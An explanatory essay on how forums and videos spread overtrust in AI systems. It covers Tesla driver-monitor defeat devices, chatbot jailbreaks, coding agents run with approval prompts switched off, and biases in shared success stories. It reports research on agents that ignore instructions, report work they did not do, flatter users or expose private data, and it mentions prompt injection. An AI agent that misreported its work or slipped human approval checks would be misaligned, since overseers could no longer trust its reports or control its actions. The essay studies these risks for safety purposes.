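# How online user communities spread norms of trusting AI beyond its limits

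## Trust, safeguards and group norms

People who use the same AI system often compare notes on it in online forums, video feeds, chat groups and comment sections. Much of the discussion is about how far to trust the system, including how long it can run unwatched, which of its warnings matter and how to get round the features that limit it. Some of this advice is sound and keeps newcomers out of trouble, but some encourages overtrust, which means trusting a system to do more than it can or to be more reliable than it is.

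Tesla's driver assistance, for example, steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. For years the cars checked for a driver by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. Drivers defeated that check with steering-wheel weights, and when the US road-safety regulator ordered the seller of one such product to stop, copies stayed on sale. Tesla then began using a cabin camera to track the driver's head and eyes. Electrek's *Tesla's self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026) reports that by June 2026 sellers on Chinese shopping sites were offering small plastic heads, at $20 to $50, that made the camera register an attentive driver. The listings called them "travel companions" and "dashboard decorations", but customer reviews showed that buyers wanted to look at their phones, eat or nap. Anyone who opened such a page learned that the trick existed, was cheap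 and was already being used by other drivers.

In August 2026 Tesla recalled 2,740,642 cars built in China. According to Sina News' *因注意力监测机制不足以为驾驶员提供视线脱离提示 特斯拉召回超274万辆汽车* (2026), the stated defect is that the cars did too little to alert drivers who looked away from the road, and the remedy is a software update that adds the cabin camera to the steering-wheel check. Hilotin, in *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs*, links the recall to the plastic heads, though that is the journalist's own reading. The update adds the kind of check that the plastic heads are meant to fool, so heads already on sale could defeat it unless Tesla has also made the camera harder to fool.

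The driver monitor in this story is a safeguard, a feature that limits use or keeps a person supervising. A workaround is a practice, setting or object that lets a user avoid a safeguard. The plastic head is a type of workaround called a defeat device, an object that people sell or use to make a driver monitor register an attentive driver when there isn't one.

### Calibrated trust

Researchers on automation had terms for such behaviour long before these cars existed. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.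 By these definitions, a sleeping driver misuses the system, although in everyday speech people say the driver "abuses" it. Any abuse would be committed by a company that automates the steering and leaves a human to watch for rare failures, which can itself promote misuse.

Disuse matters here because safeguards are also automation, and people can come to neglect them. Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers overlook how rare the thing they want to detect is. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers are dangerously inattentive in 1% of the moments a monitor checks, and that the monitor catches 95% of those moments but also flags 5% of the other moments. In 10,000 checks it gives 95 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so about five warnings in six are false. Even a driver with an accurate view of the car can want those warnings gone.

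*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. When people trust a system less than its abilities warrant, the review calls this distrust, and gives the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that might have helped them.

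Besides whether people trust a system too much or too little, Lee and See consider the resolution and specificity of that trust. Resolution is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability. Specificity is whether a person trusts each function separately and adjusts that trust as conditions change. A driver whose trust is highly specific trusts lane-keeping on a dry motorway and trusts it less when the rain starts. A one-line forum verdict such as "it drives itself now" has neither resolution nor specificity, even if it is true of most trips.

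General suspicion of automation is not the solution to overtrust. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine, but say this needs more study. They also list reputation, gossip and social norms among the influences on trust, but note that very little research had examined these for automation.

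### Mistaken beliefs and knowing violations

Lee and See describe misuse as inadvertent, which fits the crew of the Royal Majesty but not someone who pays $30 for a plastic head. Communities spread both mistaken beliefs about what a system can do and violations by people who understand the warning and deliberately bypass it.

People can hold several kinds of mistaken belief about automation. Liu and Hiraoka (2019), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, hold that overtrust requires a driver to trust the system with a task it cannot do. They sort cases by what the driver misunderstands. One driver mistakes the system's purpose and expects adaptive cruise control, which exists to save effort, to make an emergency stop. Another does not know how lane-keeping works and uses it on a road whose painted lines have faded. A third does not know that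 rain or snow can confuse radar-based braking. A fourth drives a car designed around another country's traffic rules and assumes that it will read the local signs. Liu and Hiraoka distinguish these errors from overconfidence in oneself, such as a driver's belief that he can grab the wheel in time. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) adds that people may misjudge how useful the automated and manual options are, or fail to notice that they have a choice. A confident post could spread any of these errors, even if its writer means no harm.

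*80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode* (Kenney, 2026) reports that South Korean police took action against 80 people accused of using devices to unlock Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's most advanced driver assistance, on cars without approval for it. The suspects had also traded tips on concealing the activation logs, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*, which suggests they knew they were breaking the rules. Electrek puts the number of cars with such devices at over 100,000 across countries where Tesla had no approval for the software.

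Users with a mistaken belief need better information, which can come from a product's name, its displays or the training that comes with it. Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). American buyers still see "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". A new name may help a buyer who took the old one literally, but it does nothing about an owner who hides activation logs. For that owner, the realistic options are a safeguard that is harder to fool, a penalty, or a product that gives less reason to want the workaround. Penalties work poorly against honest error because a driver who thinks he is using the car correctly does not expect to be penalized.

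Both problems often occur in the same person. The South Korean owner who knows the law may still wrongly believe that software approved for other roads will work equally well on Korean ones. A driver who dozes behind the wheel knows the rule about staying awake, but after a few hundred uneventful trips he may have decided that it is overcautious. Sociologists call this normalisation of deviance, in which breaking a safety rule comes to seem acceptable because nothing has gone wrong so far. Repeating the rule to that driver is useless because he already knows it but misjudges the risk.

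### What others do and what others approve of

A group can raise or lower its members' trust in AI without teaching them anything about it. A descriptive norm is a belief about what others in the group do, while an injunctive norm is a belief about what the group approves or disapproves of. The two can differ, as when drivers all disapprove of speeding but do it anyway.

In August 2026 a user of the social network X posted a clip of a driver asleep while his Tesla drove, with the caption "The life of a Tesla owner with FSD". The caption presents one man's behaviour as typical of owners, and a new owner who believes it has acquired a descriptive norm. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*, collects this clip with several others and argues that owners used to hide such behaviour and now advertise it. That is a journalist's impression from searching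 social media. Neither his article nor the clips can show how many owners sleep at the wheel, although viewers may well treat the clips as evidence of how common this is.

The top comment under Electrek's article on the plastic heads is an example of an injunctive norm. It begins "Completely irresponsible of the drivers doing this", and eleven readers had liked it. But the commenter then admits, through an "evil twin", to finding it hilarious that the software is so easy to fool, and argues that the problem would disappear if the car could really drive itself and Tesla accepted liability. A newcomer who reads the comment therefore learns that the group disapproves but is also amused, and that some of the blame lies with the manufacturer. Disapproval in real discussions tends to be mixed with other messages in this way, which makes its effect on behaviour hard to predict.

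### Driver assistance, chatbots and agents

Level 2 driver assistance, which includes FSD despite its name, steers and controls speed while the human must supervise at all times. Under the industry's standard scheme, which Liu and Hiraoka reproduce, the driver must still detect and respond to objects and events, and take over when the system fails. Driver monitoring supports this supervision by checking whether the driver is holding the wheel or watching the road. Before a fatal crash in the United States in 2016, in which the system's camera did not detect a white truck crossing the highway, the driver had held the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes. A person who defeats a driver monitor also endangers passengers and other road users, including pedestrians who have not agreed to the risk. Electrek notes that the US regulator had identified 80 traffic violations by cars on FSD, including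 running red lights and crossing into the wrong lane.

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and some add filters that block a reply. Users can try to get around these safeguards with a jailbreak, an input written to make the model produce what the safeguards are meant to block. Some refusals protect the user, such as a person who asks about methods of self-harm, while others protect strangers, as when someone asks for working malware. In the second case, the user who gets past the refusal may suffer none of the harm. Overtrust and workarounds can also occur separately more easily with chatbots than with cars. A person who follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a drug dose has usually not bypassed any safeguard, and a person who writes jailbreaks may have a very low opinion of the model. The two occur together when someone uses a jailbreak to get an answer and then assumes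 that it must be correct because it was hard to get.

An AI agent takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. Its typical safeguard is the approval prompt, a request for a person to confirm an action before the agent carries it out. Hobbyists who run agents such as the open-source OpenClaw on their own computers can switch these prompts off or click "yes" without reading them. In either case, nobody is supervising the agent. This puts the user's own files, accounts and money at risk first, then the people whose data is on the same machine and anyone who receives what the agent sends. Developers often supply the setting that turns prompts off, so using it may not break any rule, and whether it is unwise depends on what the agent can access.

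### Why a claim of overtrust needs a date and a version

What counts as overtrust depends on the system. Liu and Hiraoka mention an early kind of adaptive cruise control that could slow a car but not stop it. A driver who keeps his foot away from the brake while the traffic ahead comes to a halt is overtrusting that system. The same behavior may reflect an accurate view of a later system that can brake to a standstill.

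Whether a user overtrusts a system depends on the version and the situation. Let T(s) be the probability a user assigns to a system handling situation s, and let C(v, s) be the probability that version v actually handles it. The user overtrusts the system when T(s) − C(v, s) is positive. An update that raises C can close the gap without any change in the user's habits, so a practice that was reckless one year may be reasonable later. But improvement can also widen the gap if T rises faster than C. Liu and Hiraoka warn that drivers who do not understand a system's limits may overtrust it more easily as it becomes more reliable. Even a small gap can matter when the stakes are high. One failure in ten thousand is acceptable for an agent that sorts email but terrible for a car at red lights.

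The law may not change as quickly as the software. Hilotin points out that a Level 2 driver remains responsible for supervising however good the latest software is, so a habit can become technically defensible while it is still illegal. Old posts can also mislead readers, since "FSD" in a thread from two years ago refers to different software from today's "FSD", and a European owner now sees another name on the screen. Descriptions of the safeguard can become outdated too. An owner in China who wrote in July 2026 that his older Model 3 checked only the steering wheel may have been right at the time, but the August update would have made his statement wrong.

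## How other users' experiences change a person's trust

A post about an AI system describes how one version behaved for one person. To learn from it, a reader has to judge how closely that person's situation resembles her own. Suppose a programmer watches a video in which an AI assistant writes a working web form at the first attempt. The video is fair evidence that the assistant can help her if she builds similar forms, but very weak evidence if she writes software for medical devices. She then adjusts how closely she checks the assistant's work, perhaps by skimming code that she used to test. In the formula for overtrust, the video is evidence about C(v, s) for the poster's version and situation, and she uses it to set T(s) for her own situation.

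People can judge very quickly from another user's experience whether an AI tool would work for them. The title of *It would work for me too* (2022), by Cheng, Wang and colleagues, comes from a developer who decided to try GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, after watching a stranger use it on YouTube. The video was good evidence that Copilot could help the person in it, but whether it would help the viewer depended on the viewer's own project.

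### The MATCH model

In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) proposed MATCH, a general model of how people come to trust an AI system. It is named after model attributes, affordances, trustworthiness cues and heuristics. They based it on earlier research on automation and on how people judge websites, so it is a synthesis of existing findings, not an experimental result.

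In the model, trust ought to depend on what the AI can do, whether its creators meant it to serve the user, and whether it reaches its answers in a suitable way. Users cannot see these attributes directly, so they judge the AI by cues, such as a sample answer, an accuracy figure or a polished design. The cues reach them through features of the system that Liao and Sundar call affordances. People with enough time, knowledge and motivation may examine the cues carefully, but others tend to rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb. One is to assume that an AI that explains itself must be competent, without considering whether the explanation makes sense.

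Trust can therefore rise even when the AI has not improved. Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the company uses it truthfully, it reflects a real attribute of the AI, and it leads users to a level of trust that matches that attribute. Other users' reviews can meet this standard, but they can also trigger the bandwagon heuristic, the assumption that something popular must be good. A high average rating from people who use a chatbot to draft emails may be honest but would mislead someone who wants to ask about drug interactions.

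The original model concerns a single user and a system. Cheng and colleagues added two ways in which communities affect trust. Through "collective sensemaking", users compare experiences and learn about uses and failures that none of them would have come across alone. Through "community heuristics", they use votes, reputations and similar signals as shortcuts for deciding whether to accept a particular suggestion. Readers can check whether a poster's case is like theirs from a detailed account but not from a vote total, so vote totals are faster to use and easier to misapply.

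### What 17 developers learned from other users

Cheng and colleagues based this extension on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2022, just after Copilot became generally available. All of them already read or posted about AI coding tools on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Stack Overflow. They had a median of ten years' programming experience, and 15 of the 17 were men.

The interviewees wanted to see people use a tool on a real project, including its failures, with enough detail about the setup to try it themselves. Some of what they learned made them more careful. One stopped expecting another assistant, Kite, to write whole files after watching a video of it succeeding at some tasks and failing at others. A second learned from other users that Kite was weak in certain programming languages and decided to stick to one language. A third read about a security breach that Copilot's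 code had caused and began to spend more time on verification.

Developers treated a highly rated answer on Stack Overflow as code that had already worked for other people, and one was happy to copy from a user with many badges because "he probably knows what he's doing". Another pointed out that a thousand people may vote for an answer that two or three security specialists call dangerous in the comments. These votes were mostly for code that people had posted, not for the AI's output. The developers were using the forum to check the AI, and several said that Copilot offered nothing comparable.

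Communities also misled developers. One gave up on the assistant Tabnine after reading an exaggerated claim that it wrote 20 to 30% of the code in a file and finding that it mostly finished single lines. Others could not reproduce what they had seen because posters left out their settings, and some dismissed such posts as "misinformation". Trying to reproduce a result is a sensible test of a claimed success but a poor test of a rare failure, because most readers will not be able to reproduce a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts, even if the post describes it accurately.

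Cheng and colleagues describe the trust that developers built in this way as appropriate, but they did not measure it or compare it with how well the tools performed. The interviewees were explaining their own behaviour, and a follow-up collected 11 other developers' opinions of mock-ups of community features. The interviews are good evidence that posts can change how people check AI, but they cannot show whether the change is usually towards calibrated trust or away from it.

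### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, AI coding tools mostly completed code. Coding agents now also run commands, read files and install software, so developers have to decide what the agent may do as well as whether its code is right. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use these agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action, such as accessing the internet or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did the same. A forum member known for careful code may therefore be a poor guide to which actions are safe to approve without a close look.

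Developers also differed greatly in how much independence they gave their agents. Differences between people accounted for 27.6% of the variation, while the type of work accounted for only 2.1%. Group norms could be one reason, but so could temperament or experience, and Wu and colleagues do not report where developers picked up their habits. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to agree that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working (a correlation of 0.37). These developers have a motive to supervise less, although the survey doesn't show that anyone did so for this reason.

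Two other recent studies of developers are less worrying. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked people who review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, how much they trusted them at first sight. It found that 64.9% trusted AI-written changes less than human ones and only 10.9% trusted them more. Experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) enjoyed using agents but preferred to stay in charge of the work. By contrast, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), an analysis of 6,819 accepted pull requests from agents, found that peripheral contributors to a project tended to merge changes even when verification was incomplete. A newcomer who browses public projects to see how other people use agents could find either caution or incomplete checking, and which one looks normal would depend on whose work they read.

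### Experiments with other people's opinions

Unlike surveys, experiments can separate the effect of a community from the kind of person who joins it, because experimenters randomly assign what each participant hears about other users. These experiments usually reduce the community to a single sentence or number, which makes the effect easier to measure but leaves out most of what happens on a forum.

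Some early experiments of this kind used route planners. In *Modeling the antecedents of system trust*, by de Vries and Midden, 24 Dutch students directed imaginary cars across London with four planners that looked identical. Before using each one, they learned that a majority or a minority of people endorsed it. Majority endorsement strongly raised students' reported trust before use. This effect persisted if the planner's routes followed no pattern, but was gone by the end if they consistently favoured main roads. Based on the published test statistics, endorsement explained roughly 70% of the relevant variance in trust before use and 14% afterwards. Both figures are approximate because most of the tests are reported as if there had been 32 participants.

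The students stopped relying on other people's opinions because the planner behaved consistently, even though they never found out whether its routes were fast. De Vries, van den Berg and Midden (2015), in *Assessing technology in the absence of proof*, found much the same in three further experiments, in which they measured trust partly by how many credits participants staked on the planner. If this carries over to cars, a driver whose car behaves the same way every day may discount other owners' warnings about a situation that none of his own trips has included.

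People do not always change how they use a system when they change what they say about it. In *Effect of indirect information on system trust and control allocation*, De Vries and Midden (2008) recorded participants' stated trust in a route planner and whether they let it choose the route or chose it themselves. Favourable and unfavourable evaluations changed stated trust but not this choice. In a second experiment, the planner did not display its routes, and majority endorsement affected both stated trust and the choice. Other people's opinions seem to influence reliance most when users have little other information, such as when they are about to install an agent for the first time.

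In the largest of these experiments, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search answers to 4,927 US adults. For 857 of them, each answer came with a line stating what percentage of users had found such information helpful. The researchers drew the percentage at random, either from 65 to 95 or from 5 to 35, so it was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Participants still reported less trust in the answer, and less willingness to share it, when the percentage was low. Across the AI groups, people who trusted the answers more also spent less time on them. This fits the idea that trust reduces checking, but it is only a correlation, and adding a percentage did not reduce the average time spent.

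Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, measured reliance directly. In the first of their three experiments, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. All saw an AI's answers, which were right for 15 reviews and wrong for five, and some also saw another person's answers. Those who did accepted the AI's wrong answers less often, by 0.26 standard deviations when the other person usually agreed with the AI and by 0.44 when that person usually disagreed. However, they also rejected more of the AI's correct answers, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

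The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, which helps to explain this result. Let a be the fall in the chance of accepting a wrong answer, and b the rise in the chance of rejecting a right one. Over the 20 reviews, the expected gain in correct decisions is 5a − 15b, so accuracy improves only if a is more than three times b. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, a would have to be more than 99 times b. General scepticism therefore becomes a worse remedy as systems improve, unless accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

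In the third experiment, 336 people could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one, which is closer to how people use a forum. Those who asked for a second opinion relied less on the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the person giving it mostly agreed with the AI.

### Similarity, status and repetition

A real community differs from an anonymous second opinion because its members may know one another, share an identity and look up to certain people. There is much less evidence on how these ties affect trust in AI. Lu and colleagues told some of the 516 participants in their second experiment that the second opinion came from a person, and others that it came from another AI. The effects were similar, so the content seems to have mattered more than the source. But those people were anonymous online workers, and a Tesla owner may respond differently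 to a fellow owner whose posts he has read for years.

In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) had British participants read a story in which they had just joined a consulting firm and saw colleagues or a boss get help from either an AI tool or a senior analyst. In the story they then followed or ignored this example, and the client disliked the result. Participants reported more regret when they had gone against the norm. They also regretted using AI more than asking the analyst, though the difference was smaller when AI was the normal choice. Whether the example came from the boss or from colleagues made no significant difference. These results concern regret rather than reliance, but someone who expects to regret being the odd one out has a reason to copy the group. The paper also cites a 2018 experiment by Alexander and colleagues in which seeing others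 use an AI increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was.

The evidence on group identity comes mostly from other fields. Kornowicz and colleagues cite research in which new employees sometimes copied lower-ranking colleagues because those colleagues seemed more similar to them. They also cite a finding that norms from friends and family tend to have more influence than those from doctors or officials. It is reasonable to expect the same among owners of a particular car or users of a particular agent, but these studies did not test it. The fact that developers trusted users with many badges suggests that status affects trust, but nobody measured how much the badges changed the developers' behaviour.

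Research suggests that people often trust an algorithm more as they become familiar with it, but reading repeated posts about how well it works is not the same kind of familiarity. The closest evidence on second-hand reports comes from research on trust between people. Zarolia, Weisbuch and McRae (2017) had participants deal repeatedly with a partner who did or did not handle their money honestly. Despite this first-hand experience, descriptions of how the partner had treated someone else still affected trust. This is hard to reconcile with the route planner findings, where consistent experience displaced other people's opinions. Perhaps people expect a story about someone's character to stay true for longer than a rating of a machine, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

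### How communities can correct overtrust

There is a good argument that communities make trust more accurate, even though much of this evidence shows how easily other people's opinions can sway it. Serious failures are often too rare for one person to learn about from experience. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file once in every 10,000 tasks. Someone who gives it 500 tasks has only about a 5% chance of seeing this happen and will probably conclude that it never does. In a forum of 2,000 such users, the agent will delete about 100 wrong files. Even if only one victim in 20 writes about it, the other members can read five accounts of the failure. They then know that it can happen, but they can't work out how common it is from five posts, because they don't know how many tasks went well or how many victims didn't post.

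Communities can also work out which situations make a system fail. The developers in the 2022 interviews described threads in which people posted a strange suggestion from Copilot, guessed at the cause and tried to recreate it. If they succeed, readers learn when to be careful and can keep relying on the system elsewhere. Their trust then has the resolution and specificity that Lee and See wanted. This also avoids the problem Lu and colleagues found, in which second opinions made people more sceptical of both right and wrong answers. Communities can also help people who trust a system too little. For example, a developer who has had one bad experience with an assistant may learn from others that his settings caused it.

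But hearing about failures can reduce overtrust only if users then change what they do, and the survey by Wu and colleagues casts doubt on whether that happens. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear more stories and approve more actions, but after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, the odds were still about 2.8 times as high for developers who knew of such an incident or practice. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more unchecked approvals than others for six of the seven types of action.

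The survey cannot establish that hearing about accidents makes people careless, which would be odd. Perhaps people who approve actions freely run into more incidents themselves, or are more interested in reading about them. The survey question was also not specifically about online communities. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that awareness alone makes people supervise agents more closely. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read sensitive files. If inspecting diffs is part of the cause, a forum may do more good by teaching members what to check before they approve an action than by sharing another story about a deleted database.

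## Why shared successes are weak evidence of safety

Forum members can warn each other about a rare failure only if somebody posts it. Most trips with driver assistance and most tasks given to an agent end with nothing to report, and users post about very few of them. This would do little harm if users chose at random which ones to post, but an owner may be eager to show off a car that has just handled a difficult junction. If the car has just hit a kerb, the owner may be too embarrassed to mention it, or angry enough to tell everyone.

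### How selective posting distorts a feed

Let p be the probability that a trip fails, f the probability that a user posts about a failed trip, and s the probability that a user posts about a successful one. Of all trips, a fraction pf lead to posts about failures and a fraction (1 − p)s lead to posts about successes. The share of posts that show a failure is therefore

pf / (pf + (1 − p)s).

Suppose a car's AI driving system fails on one trip in 1,000, and users post 1% of successes but only 0.5% of failures. A million trips then include 1,000 failures, which produce 5 posts, and 999,000 successes, which produce 9,990. About one post in 2,000 shows a failure, so the car appears to fail half as often as it does. If failures are dramatic and users post 10% of them, the same 1,000 failures produce 100 posts, and about one post in 100 shows a failure. Anyone who assumes those posts are representative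 will think the car is ten times as dangerous as it is, and may give up a system that would have helped.

The distortion depends on how likely users are to share failures compared with successes, not on how much they leave out. In 2021, one early tester of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) said he left at least 90% of his testing time unpublished because publishing it would be too much work, according to Vice's *How Tesla's 'Self-Driving' Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics*. This wouldn't mislead anyone if he were equally likely to leave out good and bad drives.

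Readers can't work out the true failure rate from the share of posts that show failures unless they know how likely users are to post a failure compared with a success, and they rarely do. If one post in 100 shows a failure, the true rate could be about 1 in 1,000 if users are ten times as likely to post a failure as a success, or about 1 in 50 if they are half as likely. Reading more posts gives a better estimate of the share but doesn't reveal how likely users are to post each outcome.

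Even readers who allow for the bias in which stories get shared learn less from them. *Communicating with Anecdotes*, a theoretical paper from 2022, models a sender who chooses which anecdote to pass on to a receiver who reasons correctly about the sender's motives. In the model, the sender cannot push this receiver into a biased decision, but the receiver still learns less because the extreme anecdotes that a biased sender prefers are a less precise guide to the truth.

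### What people actually post

The formula allows for bias in either direction, so the bias has to be measured. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) come closest to doing this for AI agents in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find posts in which an agent departed from its user's expectations, for example by ignoring an instruction or reporting work it had not done. The model flagged 4,367 posts, or 2.7%. This is probably an undercount, since the model missed about a third of the failures that human annotators found in a validation test. The figure also differs from the share in the formula, because the remaining posts include questions and promotions as well as successes.

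The researchers then described these failures to 73 experienced users, asking each person about five of the 23 kinds. The number of Reddit reports of each kind was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03). For example, the Reddit posts contained 163 reports of agents exposing private information, which one of 14 participants had experienced, and 90 reports of agents giving in to a user against the evidence, which 15 of 17 had experienced. With so few people rating each kind, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result suggests that f varies greatly between kinds of failure, so no single correction would make a feed representative.

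Shared successes are weak evidence of safety partly because users cannot post about failures they have not noticed. Participants in a study by Mittal and colleagues tended to rate the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. One Reddit user discovered only later that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had. Until then, the user could honestly have posted about the job as a success. People also forget failures they did notice. When asked for an example without any prompts, only 36 of the study's 73 participants described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, though 13 of the 16 people later asked about it had experienced it.

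Records of the work itself also miss problems. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions but could count only the problems that developers visibly corrected, not those they silently worked around. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 99.1% of 116 developers said they had at least once accepted AI code that later revealed a subtle bug. If that is typical, a developer who has never posted about a bug has almost certainly had one. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) adds that many serious flaws are not "clickworthy", since some affect only a few users in ways that would not make a popular post.

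The balance of praise and complaints also depends on where people post. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2026), in *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE*, studied 14,714 posts on the official forum of Cursor, an AI code editor. Posts about the reliability of its agents were 81% negative and 7% positive, while posts about general experience were 22% negative and 42% positive. People often visit an official forum because they need help, so complaints are to be expected. A newcomer who reads only that forum may trust the agents less than one who watches demonstrations on YouTube, even if both are learning about the same software.

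Evidence on driver assistance is less precise. Several FSD drivers interviewed for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) had heard from other users about phantom braking, in which the car brakes for no apparent reason, before it happened to them. So owners do share failures, at least common and easily noticed ones, but they sometimes face pressure not to. Hetzner (2022), in *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video*, reports that Musk publicly rebuked an early tester for saying that a new version needed a lot of work. The tester apologised and two days later called the software "amazing". Neither source gives a figure for f or s, so the direction of the bias for driver assistance is unknown.

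### The rule of three

Even an unselected feed would need a great many successes to show that failures are rare. If trips fail independently with probability p, the chance that n trips all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

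In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) explained the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that new keyhole operations had no serious complications. None of the published series he examined included a blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. But the upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

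By the same rule, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1% after 300 clean trips. At that rate, a commuter who makes two trips a day would have a failure roughly every seven weeks. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean trips, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million.

The limit is a worst case rather than a best guess. A car with 300 clean trips has a limit ten times as high as one with 3,000, but that does not make it ten times as dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism, and that using them to compare options can lead to incoherent assessments.

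One driver's experience is even weaker evidence than 3,000 trips. If the system fails on 1 in 1,000 trips, a driver who makes 500 trips has about a 39% chance of at least one failure. About 61% of such drivers can truthfully say that the system has never failed them, but their own records cannot rule out a failure rate of 6 in 1,000, six times the true rate.

### Why clips are not independent trials

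The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance of failure. Video clips rarely meet either condition. Owners choose where to film, and 300 clips of a car crossing one quiet junction reveal little about a busy one. The software may also work better where well-known YouTubers drive than where their viewers do. Electrek (2024) relays a Business Insider report, based mostly on anonymous current and former employees, that Tesla gave data from such YouTubers "VIP" treatment when fixing problems.

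People can film several attempts and publish only the best. If a system fails half the time and its owner makes five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Tesla's 2016 promotional video used a route the company had mapped in advance. A Tesla engineer later testified that drivers had taken control during test runs and that one car had hit a fence while trying to park itself, according to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*.

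Software updates also make past successes weaker evidence, because a new version can handle some situations worse than the old one. A hundred clean trips on each of three versions therefore do not amount to 300 trials of the newest. Vice describes two people who tested the same FSD version in 2021. One was excited by how it handled an unusual road in Seattle, while the other, in Rhode Island, found it failing at things FSD had previously managed.

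The people who keep posting may also differ from those who stop. An owner who crashes might sell the car, take a lawyer's advice to stay quiet or lose interest. Ignoring these owners leads to survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only by those who came through it. Suppose 10,000 owners each make 500 trips, with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 trips. About 6,060 of them never experience a failure. If only these owners post their records, readers see just over three million trips without a failure, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of one in a million, a thousandth of the true rate. In practice some of the other owners would post too, but readers would still have to guess how many had left.

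### Normalisation of deviance

A clean record can mislead even an organisation with far better data than a forum has. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hours earlier, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could affect the O-rings, the rubber seals between booster segments. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

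The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedures before the Challenger disaster, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had expected to find that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. After each flight, engineers examined the O-rings, worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. The shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that it was "an incremental descent into poor judgment" and that nobody was playing "Russian roulette".

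Security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red, December 2025). He argues that companies let AI agents take consequential actions based on unreliable output, then relax human oversight because "it worked last time". Temporary shortcuts become routine, and people forget why the safeguards existed. He is especially worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Willison (2025), a programmer who shares this worry, asks whether anyone will care before such an attack causes obvious economic harm.

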